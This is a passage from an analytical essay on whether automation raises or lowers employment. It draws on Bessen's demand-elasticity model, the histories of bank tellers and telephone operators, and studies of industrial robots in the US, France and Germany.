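Not every distribution produces this pattern. If values follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of extremely valuable uses, ε is the same at every price above the minimum value, so employment never reverses direction. Saturation is therefore an assumption about how buyers value the product, though a very plausible one for cloth.

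### How good the estimates are

Bessen fitted a lognormal version of the model to consumption per person, with labour productivity as the only explanatory variable. The fitted curves account for at least 98 per cent of the variation in each industry and imply these elasticities:

| Industry | ε at the start | ε at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
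| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The cotton and steel estimates stop early because Americans were buying more and more imported clothes and machinery, and the consumption figures don't include the cloth and steel in them.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because each curve has three free parameters (the saturation level, and the centre and spread of the values) and can follow almost any series that climbs and then levels off. Bessen also fitted a simpler curve twice, once using productivity and once using only the calendar year. The two sets of predictions had correlations of 0.97 for textiles, 0.99 for steel and 0.75 for vehicles. He takes this as reassurance that feedback from demand to productivity doesn't distort his predictions. But it also means the data can barely separate a response to falling prices from a response to anything else that changed steadily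 over the period.

An industry whose product had faced inelastic demand from the beginning would probably never have become a large employer, and nobody would have picked it for a study like this. Bessen concedes in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* that the leading industries were by definition the ones that grew rapidly. The three cases show that employment can rise for a long time alongside automation, but not how often this happens.

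Bessen's 2017 paper includes one test outside the three industries. His model predicts that computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing than in services if demand for manufactured goods is closer to saturation. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 per cent of jobs a year in manufacturing and about 1 per cent faster job growth in other industries, although the association outside manufacturing was weak. These results fit the prediction, but manufacturing differed from services in many other ways during those years.

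### Richer buyers, more buyers and imports

An older explanation for the rise and fall is rising income. Economists have argued that families spend a smaller share of their budget on necessities as they grow richer. Bessen objects that this can't explain the nineteenth-century boom in cloth consumption, because cloth would have had to be a luxury at the time. He adds that each boom followed a particular invention: the power loom (in US mills from 1814), the Bessemer steelmaking process (1856) and Ford's assembly line (1913).

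He also argues that prices changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, US income per person rose 30-fold while output per hour in cotton rose over 800-fold. He writes that inflation-adjusted prices fell by three orders of magnitude, but this doesn't fit his equation, p = w/A. If wages rose about as fast as income per person, an 800-fold gain in productivity would lower the inflation-adjusted price about 27-fold. A fall of nearly a thousandfold fits only the price measured in hours of work, and on a logarithmic scale about half of that fall came from higher pay. For steel, where income rose 17-fold and productivity about 100-fold, higher pay accounts for more than half of the fall in the price measured in hours of work.

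Bessen's main elasticity estimates assume that a one per cent rise in wages has the same effect on demand as a one per cent fall in price. He tested for a difference and found none that was statistically significant, but wages and productivity both rose steadily for most of two centuries, so the test could not easily separate their effects. The elasticity of 2.13 for cotton in 1810 is best read as the response of demand to cloth becoming cheaper relative to wages, whether because its price fell or because wages rose.

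Population growth also created jobs. Employment changes by (ε − 1) times productivity growth, plus population growth. The US population grew by about 2.7 per cent a year in the nineteenth century, so with productivity growing by 3 per cent a year, mill employment would have risen at any ε above 0.1. A century of growing employment is therefore not by itself evidence of elastic demand. Bessen's elasticities allow for population growth because they describe consumption per person. The economic historian Robert Zevin attributed the early cotton boom mainly to the growing population of the American West, and less to rising incomes, the growth of cities and cheaper transport. Even so, he guessed that ε began at around 2.5, close to Bessen's figure.

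Trade explains part of the later decline. Bessen compared actual job losses with the losses his model predicts from productivity and demand alone. Between 1950 and 2011, the model accounts for 238,000 of the 334,000 jobs lost in textiles (71 per cent) and 361,000 of the 450,000 lost in steel (80 per cent). But it accounts for only about a third of the textile losses after 1995. He attributes most of the rest to foreign competition that destroyed the US clothing industry, the mills' main customer. These shares are rough because they depend on extending the fitted curves beyond the years of data used to fit them.

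Some of the new demand replaced demand for other products. US production of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921. The elasticity of 6.77 for early motor vehicles therefore includes people who gave up horses, and elastic demand for cars did not help carriage makers. New uses can also shift the whole distribution of values, which the model holds fixed, as when carmaking became a large new use for steel. Bessen counts vehicles without adjusting for quality, so the 2007 elasticity of 0.15 reflects how many cars people wanted and leaves out how much more they would pay for better ones.

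### Hand weavers and mill workers

Bessen (2018) argues in *AI and Jobs* that technology rarely replaces workers completely. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But an occupation can remain in the census after losing most of its workers, and a single title such as "weaver" can cover jobs as different as working a handloom at home and minding power looms in a mill.

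The equation p = w/A, rearranged as w = p · A, shows why growth in the mills did so little for handloom weavers. The power loom raised A for mill workers and lowered the price of weaving for everyone. A handloom weaver's A stayed the same, so if the price of weaving a yard halved, a weaver who made as many yards as before earned half as much. Buyers ordered far more cloth, but the mills could supply it for less than handloom weavers could. The weavers were in the same position as Jevons's sailmakers, and handloom weaving of cotton in Britain had almost died out by the later nineteenth century.

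Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that real wages for British cotton weavers did not rise for decades, even as cotton textiles became one of the country's largest industries. Drawing on the historian E. P. Thompson, they add that automation forced workers into unhealthy factories where they had little autonomy and employers watched them closely. The economist David Ricardo first expected machinery to help workers but later changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more valuable, or with enough extra hiring in complementary sectors.

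Bessen's data can't show whether American mill workers did better, because his wage series covers manufacturing as a whole. His model assumes that mills hire at the going wage, so elastic demand in the model adds jobs but doesn't raise pay.

### Two centuries of occupations

The handloom weavers' experience suggests that an occupation can decline inside a growing industry. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Technology and Labor Markets* on how common this has been. They had a language model list the tasks of every US census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, then compared these lists with the text of patents. They counted a task as exposed if its description closely resembled many patents from the same period.

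Occupations whose tasks were one standard deviation more exposed on average grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over the following decade. The effect is modest, since ten-year growth rates have a standard deviation of about 75 per cent. For a given average, occupations did better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, which is consistent with workers moving to their remaining tasks. Employment also grew faster in industries where patenting was accelerating, by 8 to 10 percentage points over a decade for one standard deviation. This looks like a scale effect, but the economist Christina Patterson points out in a published comment that the measure also counts inventions that expanded an industry's market without automating anything.

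Between 1880 and 1920 the link between exposure and employment disappears. One possible reason, based on Bessen's account, is that demand for many manufactured goods was probably still elastic. Schmidt and colleagues suggest others: machinery that complemented workers, railways that opened new markets, mass immigration and unreliable occupation records. From 1910 onwards, employment in more exposed occupations fell relative to less exposed ones, both before and after the 1960s, with no early period of growth like the one in Bessen's industries. But because the study compares occupations with one another, it can't show whether technology raised or lowered employment overall.

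Cognitive tasks are an exception. Their exposure to new technology was associated with employment growth between 1910 and 1970 and with decline between 1960 and 2020. This pattern resembles the rise and fall in cotton employment, but Schmidt and colleagues attribute it to a change in technology rather than to saturated demand. They argue that earlier inventions supported cognitive work, while computers began to do it.

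They also use the historical results to project the effects of AI. The data imply a substitution elasticity of about 4.6 between workers and machines within a task, and they take the demand elasticity for occupations to be 1.34, as Carpena and Galle do. Because the substitution elasticity is so much higher than the demand elasticity, AI that affects most of an occupation's tasks reduces demand for its workers. They project that, over ten years, demand for the most educated occupations will fall by 0.65 per cent a year relative to the least educated, reversing the twentieth-century trend. The projection assumes that AI won't affect cognitive tasks that take more than five years to learn, which already looks too cautious.

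### If the price falls in years

In Bessen's model, employment depends on the price, so the same rise and decline happen sooner when the price falls faster. At cotton's rate of productivity growth, the price relative to wages halves about every 23 years. In the exponential example above, employment would then grow fivefold over 46 years and lose almost half of its peak over the next 46. If AI halved the price of a service every year, the industry would need five times as many workers within two years and would dismiss nearly half of them over the next two.

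Few professions could train people that quickly. Much of the boom would probably appear as higher pay and long waiting lists, which would give firms a strong reason to automate the remaining tasks. By the time clients had worked out what to do with a service at half its original price, the price might have fallen to an eighth, and the service might need far fewer people.

Growth in population and income greatly enlarged the market for cloth over a century, but over five years it might add only 10 or 15 per cent to the demand for a service. Almost all of the extra demand would have to come from the lower price, so the service would need a lot of unmet demand at the outset. Even then, Bessen is optimistic only about the next 10 or 20 years. He expects that if AI quickly cuts the cost of financial, health and other services, demand for them will become less elastic and employment could fall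 as it did in cotton.

Slow change also gives workers more time to adjust, but Schmidt and colleagues find that the losses fell more on older workers than on young people who chose other careers. Over a decade, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with employment growth that was 11 percentage points lower among workers aged 46 to 65 at the start, and about 2 points lower among those aged 16 to 25. In the discussion published with the paper, the economist Katharine Abraham warned that rapid adoption of AI could be more disruptive than these gradual cases. If an occupation loses half its jobs over 46 years, it can shrink mostly through retirement, but if it loses them in two years, employers have to lay people off.

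## Bank tellers and telephone operators

Economists often cite bank tellers as evidence that an occupation can survive automation, because American banks employed about as many tellers after installing hundreds of thousands of cash machines as before. By contrast, when a US city switched to dial telephones, most of its jobs for young telephone operators disappeared at once. In both occupations, a machine took over the most common task and customers did part of the work themselves.

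### The standard account of cash machines

Chemical Bank installed the first cash machine in the US in 1969, on Long Island. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). In *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, the blogger David Oks (2026) puts a bank's cost at 27 cents for a machine transaction and $1.07 for one with a teller.

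The usual explanation comes from Bessen, and Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) summarises it. Cash machines let a bank run a branch with fewer tellers. That made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them, and these needed tellers too. Tellers also took on work that the machines couldn't do. By 2008, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, banks were training them to spot customers who might want other financial services.

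The timing fits this account less well than people usually assume. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970. If the counts are comparable, the occupation grew by about two thirds over the next 15 years, when cash machines were still fairly rare, and by only 5 per cent over the 17 years after that, when they became common.

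### What the Federal Reserve study counted

Oks quotes a more precise version from the economist David Autor, in which the average branch lost over a third of its tellers from 1988 to 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent. Both figures match those in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), a Federal Reserve study of more than 2,000 local markets.

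But Hannan and Hanweck counted everyone who worked in a branch, including managers and loan officers, not just tellers. They took census counts of bank offices in each size band (1–4 employees, 5–9 and so on), assigned each office the midpoint of its band, and left out offices with more than 100 employees, which were probably headquarters. By this measure, the average urban branch of a commercial bank shrank from about 20 employees in 1988 to 16 in 1994 and a little over 13 in 2004. Oks makes the same mistake as Autor when he writes that branches went from 21 tellers to about 13.

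The growth in branches is also smaller than it looks, because the figure of more than 40 per cent covers only commercial banks. Savings associations, which also take deposits, were closing branches or selling them to commercial banks during the same years.

| Growth in branches, 1988–2006 | Commercial banks only | Including savings associations |
|---|---|---|
| All US | 39% | 12% |
| Urban areas | 43% | 13% |
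| Rural areas | 27% | 10% |

If the number of tellers grew by 5 per cent and the number of branches by 12 per cent, tellers per branch fell by about 6 per cent, not by a third. This figure is rough because the two periods don't match exactly and credit unions also employ tellers. Still, it suggests that banks removed far fewer tellers from each branch than in the standard account, so new branches had much less displacement to offset.

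### How much of the demand explanation survives

Banks also opened branches because many states lifted limits during the period on how many branches a bank could have or where it could open them. Hannan and Hanweck estimate that full freedom to open branches within a state raised the number of branches by about 10 per cent in urban markets and 5 per cent in rural ones. In Illinois, which had been especially strict, the number of banking offices grew by about 66 per cent between 1994 and 2006.

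Population and income mattered even more. In urban markets, 10 per cent more people went with about 7 per cent more branches, and 10 per cent more income per person with about 6 per cent more. Between 1988 and 2005 the US population grew by 21 per cent and real disposable income by nearly 66 per cent, which is about 37 per cent per person. Applying the urban estimates to the whole country gives

1.21^0.70 × 1.37^0.60 ≈ 1.38

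or 38 per cent more branches, about three times the actual increase. The extrapolation is crude, since the estimates come from comparing local markets with one another and leave out whatever affected all of them at once, such as online banking. But it leaves no unexplained boom in branches for cheaper staffing to account for. At most, cheaper staffing kept the number of branches from growing even more slowly.

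It is also hard to identify a price that fell, because few customers pay to see a teller. Hannan and Hanweck assume that banks attract deposits either by paying more interest or by offering more convenient branches, so banks could pass on a saving on staff by giving customers a shorter trip to a branch. Some new branches probably also drew customers from other banks. Economists call this business stealing, and it need not increase total demand. Consistent with this, Hannan and Hanweck found more branches in markets that a few large banks didn't dominate.

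One of Hannan and Hanweck's results does support the standard account. Markets where the number of branches grew fastest also had the largest falls in staff per branch. Banks may have opened more branches because each needed fewer people, or the new branches, such as supermarket counters, may have been smaller than the old ones. Hannan and Hanweck mention both possibilities but couldn't test them because they had no data on cash machines.

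Cheaper branches may have saved some teller jobs, but nobody has shown how many. The case is poor evidence that demand for banking was elastic, since a larger and richer population could have kept tellers employed even if ε had been well below 1.

### Tellers after 2010

The number of tellers has fallen steeply since 2010, though the size of the fall depends on which tellers one counts.

| Measure | First year | Last year | Change |
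|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment projections | 560,000 (2010) | 339,200 (2025) | −39% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, employer survey | 544,150 (2011) | 340,820 (2023) | −37% |
| Full-time tellers only, from Oks | 332,000 (2010) | 164,000 (2022) | −51% |

The employer survey described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers both full-time and part-time employees. It pools three years of answers, so it is slow to show sudden changes. The Bureau's projections are the most convenient series for following tellers over time. In that series, the number of tellers had fallen by only 10 per cent by 2016, to 502,700, and most of the decline came later. Oks's count of full-time tellers had already fallen by 29 per cent by 2016.

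US vice president J. D. Vance told an interviewer that there were more tellers today than when the cash machine was invented. Oks cites the decline to argue that there are far fewer. But by the Ford School's figure for 1970, Vance is still narrowly right about the total, although the US workforce has roughly doubled since then.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not predict the decline. It expected online and mobile banking to reduce demand for tellers, yet forecast that their number would grow by 1 per cent between 2010 and 2020. The latest edition of its *Tellers* projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035, to 294,500.

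Tellers' pay has risen as their jobs have declined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* lists the median teller's annual pay as $24,590. By May 2025 it was $43,030, a rise of 75 per cent, while consumer prices rose by a little over 40 per cent. Autor and Thompson found the same combination of higher pay and fewer jobs in occupations that lost their simpler tasks. But pay at the bottom of the US labour market also rose quickly after the pandemic, and tellers still earn less than the median worker.

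Some of the decline in teller numbers may reflect a change in job title. Kiernan reports in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* that banks have been replacing tellers with "universal bankers", who also sell products and need to know more about lending. Pay for these jobs and similar ones has fallen from nearly $70,000 when they appeared in the early 2010s to about $52,000. Kiernan also finds that only 4 per cent of tellers move into better-paid roles such as loan officer, so the new jobs aren't an easy alternative for most of them.

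### Mobile banking and the branch

Oks blames the decline on the smartphone. Cash machines took over some of tellers' work, but customers still came to the branch, and banks gave tellers other work there. Banking apps let customers stay away altogether, and a branch without visitors has little use for tellers. His example is Bank of America, which closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025 and whose chief executive called the iPhone a "game changer". Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits a change in the law, the Check 21 Act of 2003, with helping to make it possible to deposit cheques by phone.

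Adams and Sherlund (2025), in *Where’s The Bank?*, report survey figures on how American households mainly do their banking:

| Main method | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile banking | 5.5% | 48.3% |
| Online banking | 33.2% | 19.8% |
| Bank teller | 33.3% | 15.1% |
| Cash machine | 24.4% | 13.8% |

The decline in branches began too early for phones to have started it. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan) shows that closures have exceeded openings every year since 2010, when very few people could have been doing most of their banking by phone. The financial crisis and banking on home computers are more likely causes of those first closures. But the early decline was small. The number of bank and savings institution branches fell from a peak of about 99,500 to 94,725 in 2014, then to 76,742 by 2024. The larger fall coincides with the growth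 of mobile banking, as it should if Oks is right.

The location of the closures also gives him some support. Narayanan and colleagues find that banks recently closed about 5 per cent of branches a year where depositors were most sensitive to interest rates, compared with less than 2 per cent where they were less sensitive. Rate-sensitive depositors tend to be younger and better educated, and they take up mobile banking quickly. But banks have another reason to close these branches, since they earn little from customers who leave whenever another bank pays more. The pandemic sped up the closures, which passed 4,000 in 2020.

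Branch closures explain only about half of the loss of teller jobs. From the peak to 2024, the number of branches fell by 23 per cent, or 19 per cent including credit unions, whose branch numbers hardly changed. Teller jobs fell by 39 per cent, so the average branch has a fifth to a quarter fewer tellers. Phones could explain that too, if fewer customers visit. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics also describes better cash machines and video kiosks that let one teller serve several branches. Cash machines may therefore now be displacing tellers, several decades after they were introduced.

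In 2023, 68 per cent of households still used a teller at least sometimes, so Oks overstates the change when he writes that mobile banking left no reason for the physical bank to exist. Adams and Sherlund calculate that the average distance to the nearest branch grew by between 0.02 and 0.28 miles from 2014 to 2024, depending on population density. Banks mostly closed branches that had another nearby, which suggests that many places were saturated with branches.

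### How dial telephones replaced operators

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In a dial system, pulses from the caller's dial move switching equipment at the exchange until it reaches the right line. Operators once made up more than half of the workforce of AT&T, the dominant US telephone company (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). AT&T began to mechanise its exchanges in the late 1910s because manual switching had become so expensive as the network grew. Every new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so operators had more switchboard positions to learn and more calls passed through several positions.

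In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) study what happened to the operators. They used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to work out when each city switched to dial, then linked the dates to census records. Their main sample is 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched. Feigenbaum and Gross compare each of these 261 cities, before and after the switch, with cities that had not switched.

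The comparison works only if the cities would otherwise have developed alike. Larger cities generally adopted dial telephones first, so the study controls for population. Much of the remaining variation in timing looks accidental. The mill town of Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't get them until March 1939. Before the change, employment of young women followed similar trends in both groups of cities.

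After a city switched, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. These women had made up most of the workforce, partly because AT&T didn't hire Black operators until after 1940. The lost jobs were about 2 per cent of the group's employment in those cities. But because up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, the change closed off a first job for a much larger share of young women.

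The national totals hid most of this for at least a decade.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Of these, white, US-born women aged 16–25 | 52,000 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| Operators in other industries | 2,000 | 6,000 | 23,000 | 41,000 |

By 1930, 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials, yet the industry employed 35 per cent more operators than in 1920. Cities with manual exchanges were still hiring, and businesses such as hotels wanted operators for their own switchboards. An observer in 1930 could have mistaken this growth for an effect of dial telephones. In 1940 there were still more operators than in 1920, but by then most were older women.

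### Calls that needed no operator

Americans were making more than 65 million calls a day by the 1920s, and the number kept growing. This growth created little work for operators in cities with dial service, because subscribers connected the additional local calls themselves. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, and this harder work went to experienced women. AT&T expected dial service to reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent. With a reduction that large and the same mix of calls, traffic would have had to grow fivefold to keep them all employed.

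Feigenbaum and Gross find that telephone rates usually went up when a city switched to dialling, because the companies used the cost of the new equipment to justify higher rates to regulators. Lower prices therefore did not encourage people to call more. They also estimate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Automation thus contributed little to the growth in calls, which came more from an increase in subscribers.

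### The women who lost the job and the women who never had it

Most women changed their surname when they married, so researchers usually can't follow them from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross got around this with family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

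Operators whose city switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone-industry operators ten years later. The effect looks small next to the fall in jobs because most young operators would have left within ten years anyway. Women over 25 had more to lose because many had made a career of the job, and they were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators of any age who still had a job were 10 points more likely to have moved to a worse-paid occupation, and the typical pay in their new occupation was about 5 per cent lower than it would have been without the change.

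Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of young women with a job did not measurably change. Among those employed, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8. Women in their early twenties were more likely to find office work, which paid about as much as the telephone exchange, while teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

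The result is somewhat less certain than it sounds. The lost jobs were a small share of all young women's employment, and the estimates can only just rule out an equally large fall in the number of young women working. For wages, the data can't rule out a rise or fall of 10 per cent.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers outside the telephone industry found new uses for women who would otherwise have become operators. Telephone prices hadn't fallen, so the jobs didn't come from a scale effect in telephones. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, such as doctors' offices, which might hire a stenographer to take notes. This recovery depended on the local economy. Young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial in the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Great Depression.

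### Comparing the two on the four questions

| Question | Cash machines, 1985–2002 | Mobile banking, since 2010 | Dial telephones, 1920–1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the price fall? | Not visibly, though banking became more convenient | Yes, in customers' time | No, rates usually rose |
| Did the quantity bought rise by more than enough? | Roughly enough, mostly for other reasons | No, visits to branches fell | No, although calls increased |
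| Did the extra output need people? | Yes, new branches needed tellers | Hardly any tellers | Few operators for local calls |
| What happened to pay? | Unclear | Tellers' real pay rose | Displaced operators moved to lower-paid occupations |

None of the three columns shows the full demand argument, in which a lower price leads to more sales and more jobs. Tellers kept their jobs in the 1990s mainly because the market for banking was growing and branches still needed people. The market for telephone calls was growing too, but local calls no longer needed an operator.

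Based on the history of bank tellers, Oks expects AI to displace few workers as long as companies fit it into jobs designed for people, and many more once they reorganise their work around it. Telephone operators are a counterexample to the first part of this prediction. Dial equipment fitted into the existing network and did the operators' task for the same subscribers, yet it eliminated most of the jobs for young operators as soon as it arrived. Connecting local calls was nearly all these operators did, whereas tellers who handled less cash could sell credit cards instead.

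## Industrial robots in the United States and Europe

Industrial robots spread through many industries at once, and some regions and firms installed far more than others, so economists can compare regions and firms instead of following a single occupation. The International Federation of Robotics counts a machine as a robot if it runs without an operator and factories can reprogram it for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, so a power loom doesn't count. Between 1993 and 2007 the number of robots roughly quadrupled in the US and western Europe, and the car industry had the largest share.

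US regions with more robots lost jobs, French firms that bought robots hired people, and German regions lost factory jobs but seem to have gained about as many in services. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears when we separate what happens to a firm from what happens to its industry.

### Robots and local employment in the US

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compare 722 US commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they predict it from the zone's industries:

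robot exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose carmaking provides 20 per cent of a zone's jobs and gains 10 robots per thousand workers, while furniture making provides 10 per cent and gains one. The zone's exposure is 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1 robots per thousand workers. The full measure also subtracts the robots an industry would have added because its output grew.

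A US carmaker might buy robots because its unions won a pay rise, or because it was already in trouble. To exclude such reasons, Acemoglu and Restrepo use only the part of US exposure predicted by robot growth in five European countries and each zone's industries in 1970. The estimates could still be biased if something else hurt the same industries on both continents. But zones with high exposure had no unusual trend in jobs or wages between 1970 and 1990, and the results hold without Detroit and after controlling for Chinese imports.

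From 1993 to 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. An increase of that size lowered a commuting zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 per cent relative to zones without robots, a loss of about six jobs per robot. Some of the lost jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, probably because people who had lost factory pay spent less locally. By comparison, Chinese imports lowered the employment rate by about one percentage point.

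The estimated national effect is about half as large, a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate and 0.42 per cent in wages, or 3.3 jobs lost per robot. Robots in Michigan make cars cheaper in Oregon and earn profits for shareholders there, but a comparison between zones misses these gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo account for these gains using a model that relies on several assumed values, so the national figures are less certain than the local ones.

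Output in the three manufacturing industries that adopted the most robots (cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products) grew by 2 to 4 per cent a year between 1992 and 2007. Across industries, more robots were associated with faster output growth but falling employment, so sales did not grow enough to offset the labour saved.

The model also shows how much growth would have been enough. Let π be the fraction of the cost that a firm saves when a robot takes over a task, and α the share of production costs that goes on tasks robots or people could do. While people still do nearly all of these tasks, the break-even elasticity for an industry is

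ε = 1 + (1 − π) / (απ)

Acemoglu and Restrepo set π at 0.3 and α at 0.67, which gives a break-even elasticity of about 4.5. Based on earlier research, they take the actual elasticity of demand between industries to be 1. At that value, automating one per cent of an industry's work lowers its employment by about 0.7 per cent relative to other industries.

### French firms that bought robots

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) follows 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 of them bought robots, but these were mostly large firms and employed 20 per cent of the manufacturing workforce.

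Hours worked at firms that adopted robots grew by 10.9 per cent more than at similar firms in the same industry, or by 5.4 per cent more when larger firms are given more weight. Output, measured as sales minus the cost of materials, grew by about 20 per cent more. Adopters that exported also seem to have cut their prices, by 1 to 6 per cent relative to other exporters. Hourly pay rose by about 1 per cent, but this gain disappears when larger firms are given more weight.

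On the four questions, these firms appear to support the demand argument. Their prices fell, and sales rose by more than enough to offset the labor saved on each unit, so the firms needed more workers. One reason for doubt is that firms expecting more orders are more likely to buy robots, so some adopters would have grown anyway.

The other reason is business stealing, in which an adopter grows at the expense of its rivals. A company's hours worked fell by 2.5 per cent when the share of its competition that used robots rose by 10 percentage points. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate this by comparing companies in the same main industry that also sell in different secondary markets. Across manufacturing, adopters' own growth raised employment by 0.7 per cent and their rivals' losses lowered it by 3.9 per cent, a net fall of 3.2 per cent.

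The size of the net fall is uncertain. A version that compares firms within broader industry groups gives 1.2 per cent. Direct comparisons across 240 industries give 1.4 to 2.6 per cent, but are too imprecise to rule out zero effect. None of these figures includes jobs that cheaper goods might support in other industries.

### Why one firm's demand is more elastic than its industry's

A firm that cuts its price sells more to its existing customers and also wins customers from its rivals. If every firm cuts its price by the same percentage, nobody has a reason to switch, and only the first effect remains. In a standard model of competition, the elasticity a single firm faces is

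ε(firm) = m · ε(industry) + (1 − m) · η

where m is the firm's market share and η measures how readily buyers switch between firms. For a small firm, m is close to zero, so its demand depends almost entirely on η.

Suppose firms A and B each employ 100 people and have half of the market. The industry's elasticity is 1, so buyers' total spending is fixed, and η is 6. Each firm therefore faces an elasticity of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5.

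Firm A now installs robots that save 20 per cent of the labour in each unit. Wages are 60 per cent of its costs, so this cuts total costs by 12 per cent, and the robots add back 2 per cent. A lowers its price by 10 per cent. To keep all its workers, it has to sell 25 per cent more, which requires an elasticity of about 2.1. A's sales rise by 40 per cent, mostly by taking sales from B.

| | Workers at A | Workers at B | Industry |
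|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Only A installs robots | 112 | 74 | 186 |
| Both install robots | 89 | 89 | 178 |

A researcher who compared A with B after the first step would conclude that robots create jobs. But A's growth depends on B not having robots, and once B installs them too, both firms employ fewer people than at the start. B's workers are better off if B adopts, because 11 of them lose their jobs instead of 26. So managers and workers in every firm can have good reasons to want robots that reduce employment in the industry. Studies of firms that adopt AI have the same problem when they compare those firms with non-adopters.

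Even an adopter doesn't always grow. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, its employment rises relative to its rivals' only if

(η − 1) · (1 − θ) · ln(w/r) > 1

where θ is the machines' share of its costs, w is the cost of having people do a task and r is the cost of having a robot do it. With η = 6 and θ = 0.4, the robot has to be at least 28 per cent cheaper. A robot that saves less than that reduces employment even at the firm that buys it, as with the "so-so" automation described earlier.

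### Growing at other countries' expense

*Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about France. It examines investment between 1995 and 2017 in modern manufacturing equipment, which includes robots and many other machines. The sample covers 255 industries, 1,599 firms and 2,773 plants, according to *Increasing Investment in Capital Automation Would Help Manufacturing Workers* (2023), a commentary from ITIF, a US technology think tank.

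More investment led to more employment in plants, firms and whole industries, even for unskilled industrial workers. Sales, exports and profits rose, consumer prices fell, and wages did not change. A companion paper, *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), finds that both employment and wages rose in French commuting zones that invested more.

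However, industry-level employment grew only where French producers competed with imports. Aghion and colleagues attribute this to business stealing across countries. When firm A installs robots, French employment falls by 14 if firm B is also in France. If B is in Spain, French employment rises by 12 and Spanish employment falls by 26. The two countries together still lose 14 jobs, but French data would include only the gain of 12.

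The formula for a single firm also works for a country's industry, where m is the industry's share of its market. Acemoglu and Restrepo use an elasticity of 5 between versions of a product from different places, a typical value in trade research. An industry with a tenth of its market would then face an elasticity of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, just above their break-even figure of 4.5. If it had the whole market, it would face an elasticity of 1 and lose jobs.

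This makes automation attractive to an exporting country, and a country that holds back may lose jobs to those that don't. But not every country can gain this way, because if they all automate equally, relative prices stay the same and employment depends on the elasticity of world demand for the product.

### Germany: fewer factory jobs, more service jobs

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. Germany had far more robots per worker than the US. Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs outside manufacturing, and total employment hardly changed. In *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, Südekum, Dauth and colleagues concluded that robots caused the loss of about 275,000 manufacturing jobs, almost 23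 per cent of the sector's decline over the period.

The gain in services is uncertain. Districts with similar industries tend to gain and lose jobs together, and once the margins of error allow for this, neither the manufacturing loss nor the service gain is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Most of the new jobs were in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. Some may be existing jobs that were reclassified, because a car plant's cleaner counts as a service worker once the job moves to an outside contractor. Dauth and colleagues mention outsourcing as a possible factor. They also find that the gain came mainly from robots in carmaking, a large export industry, so part of it may depend on sales that foreign carmakers lost.

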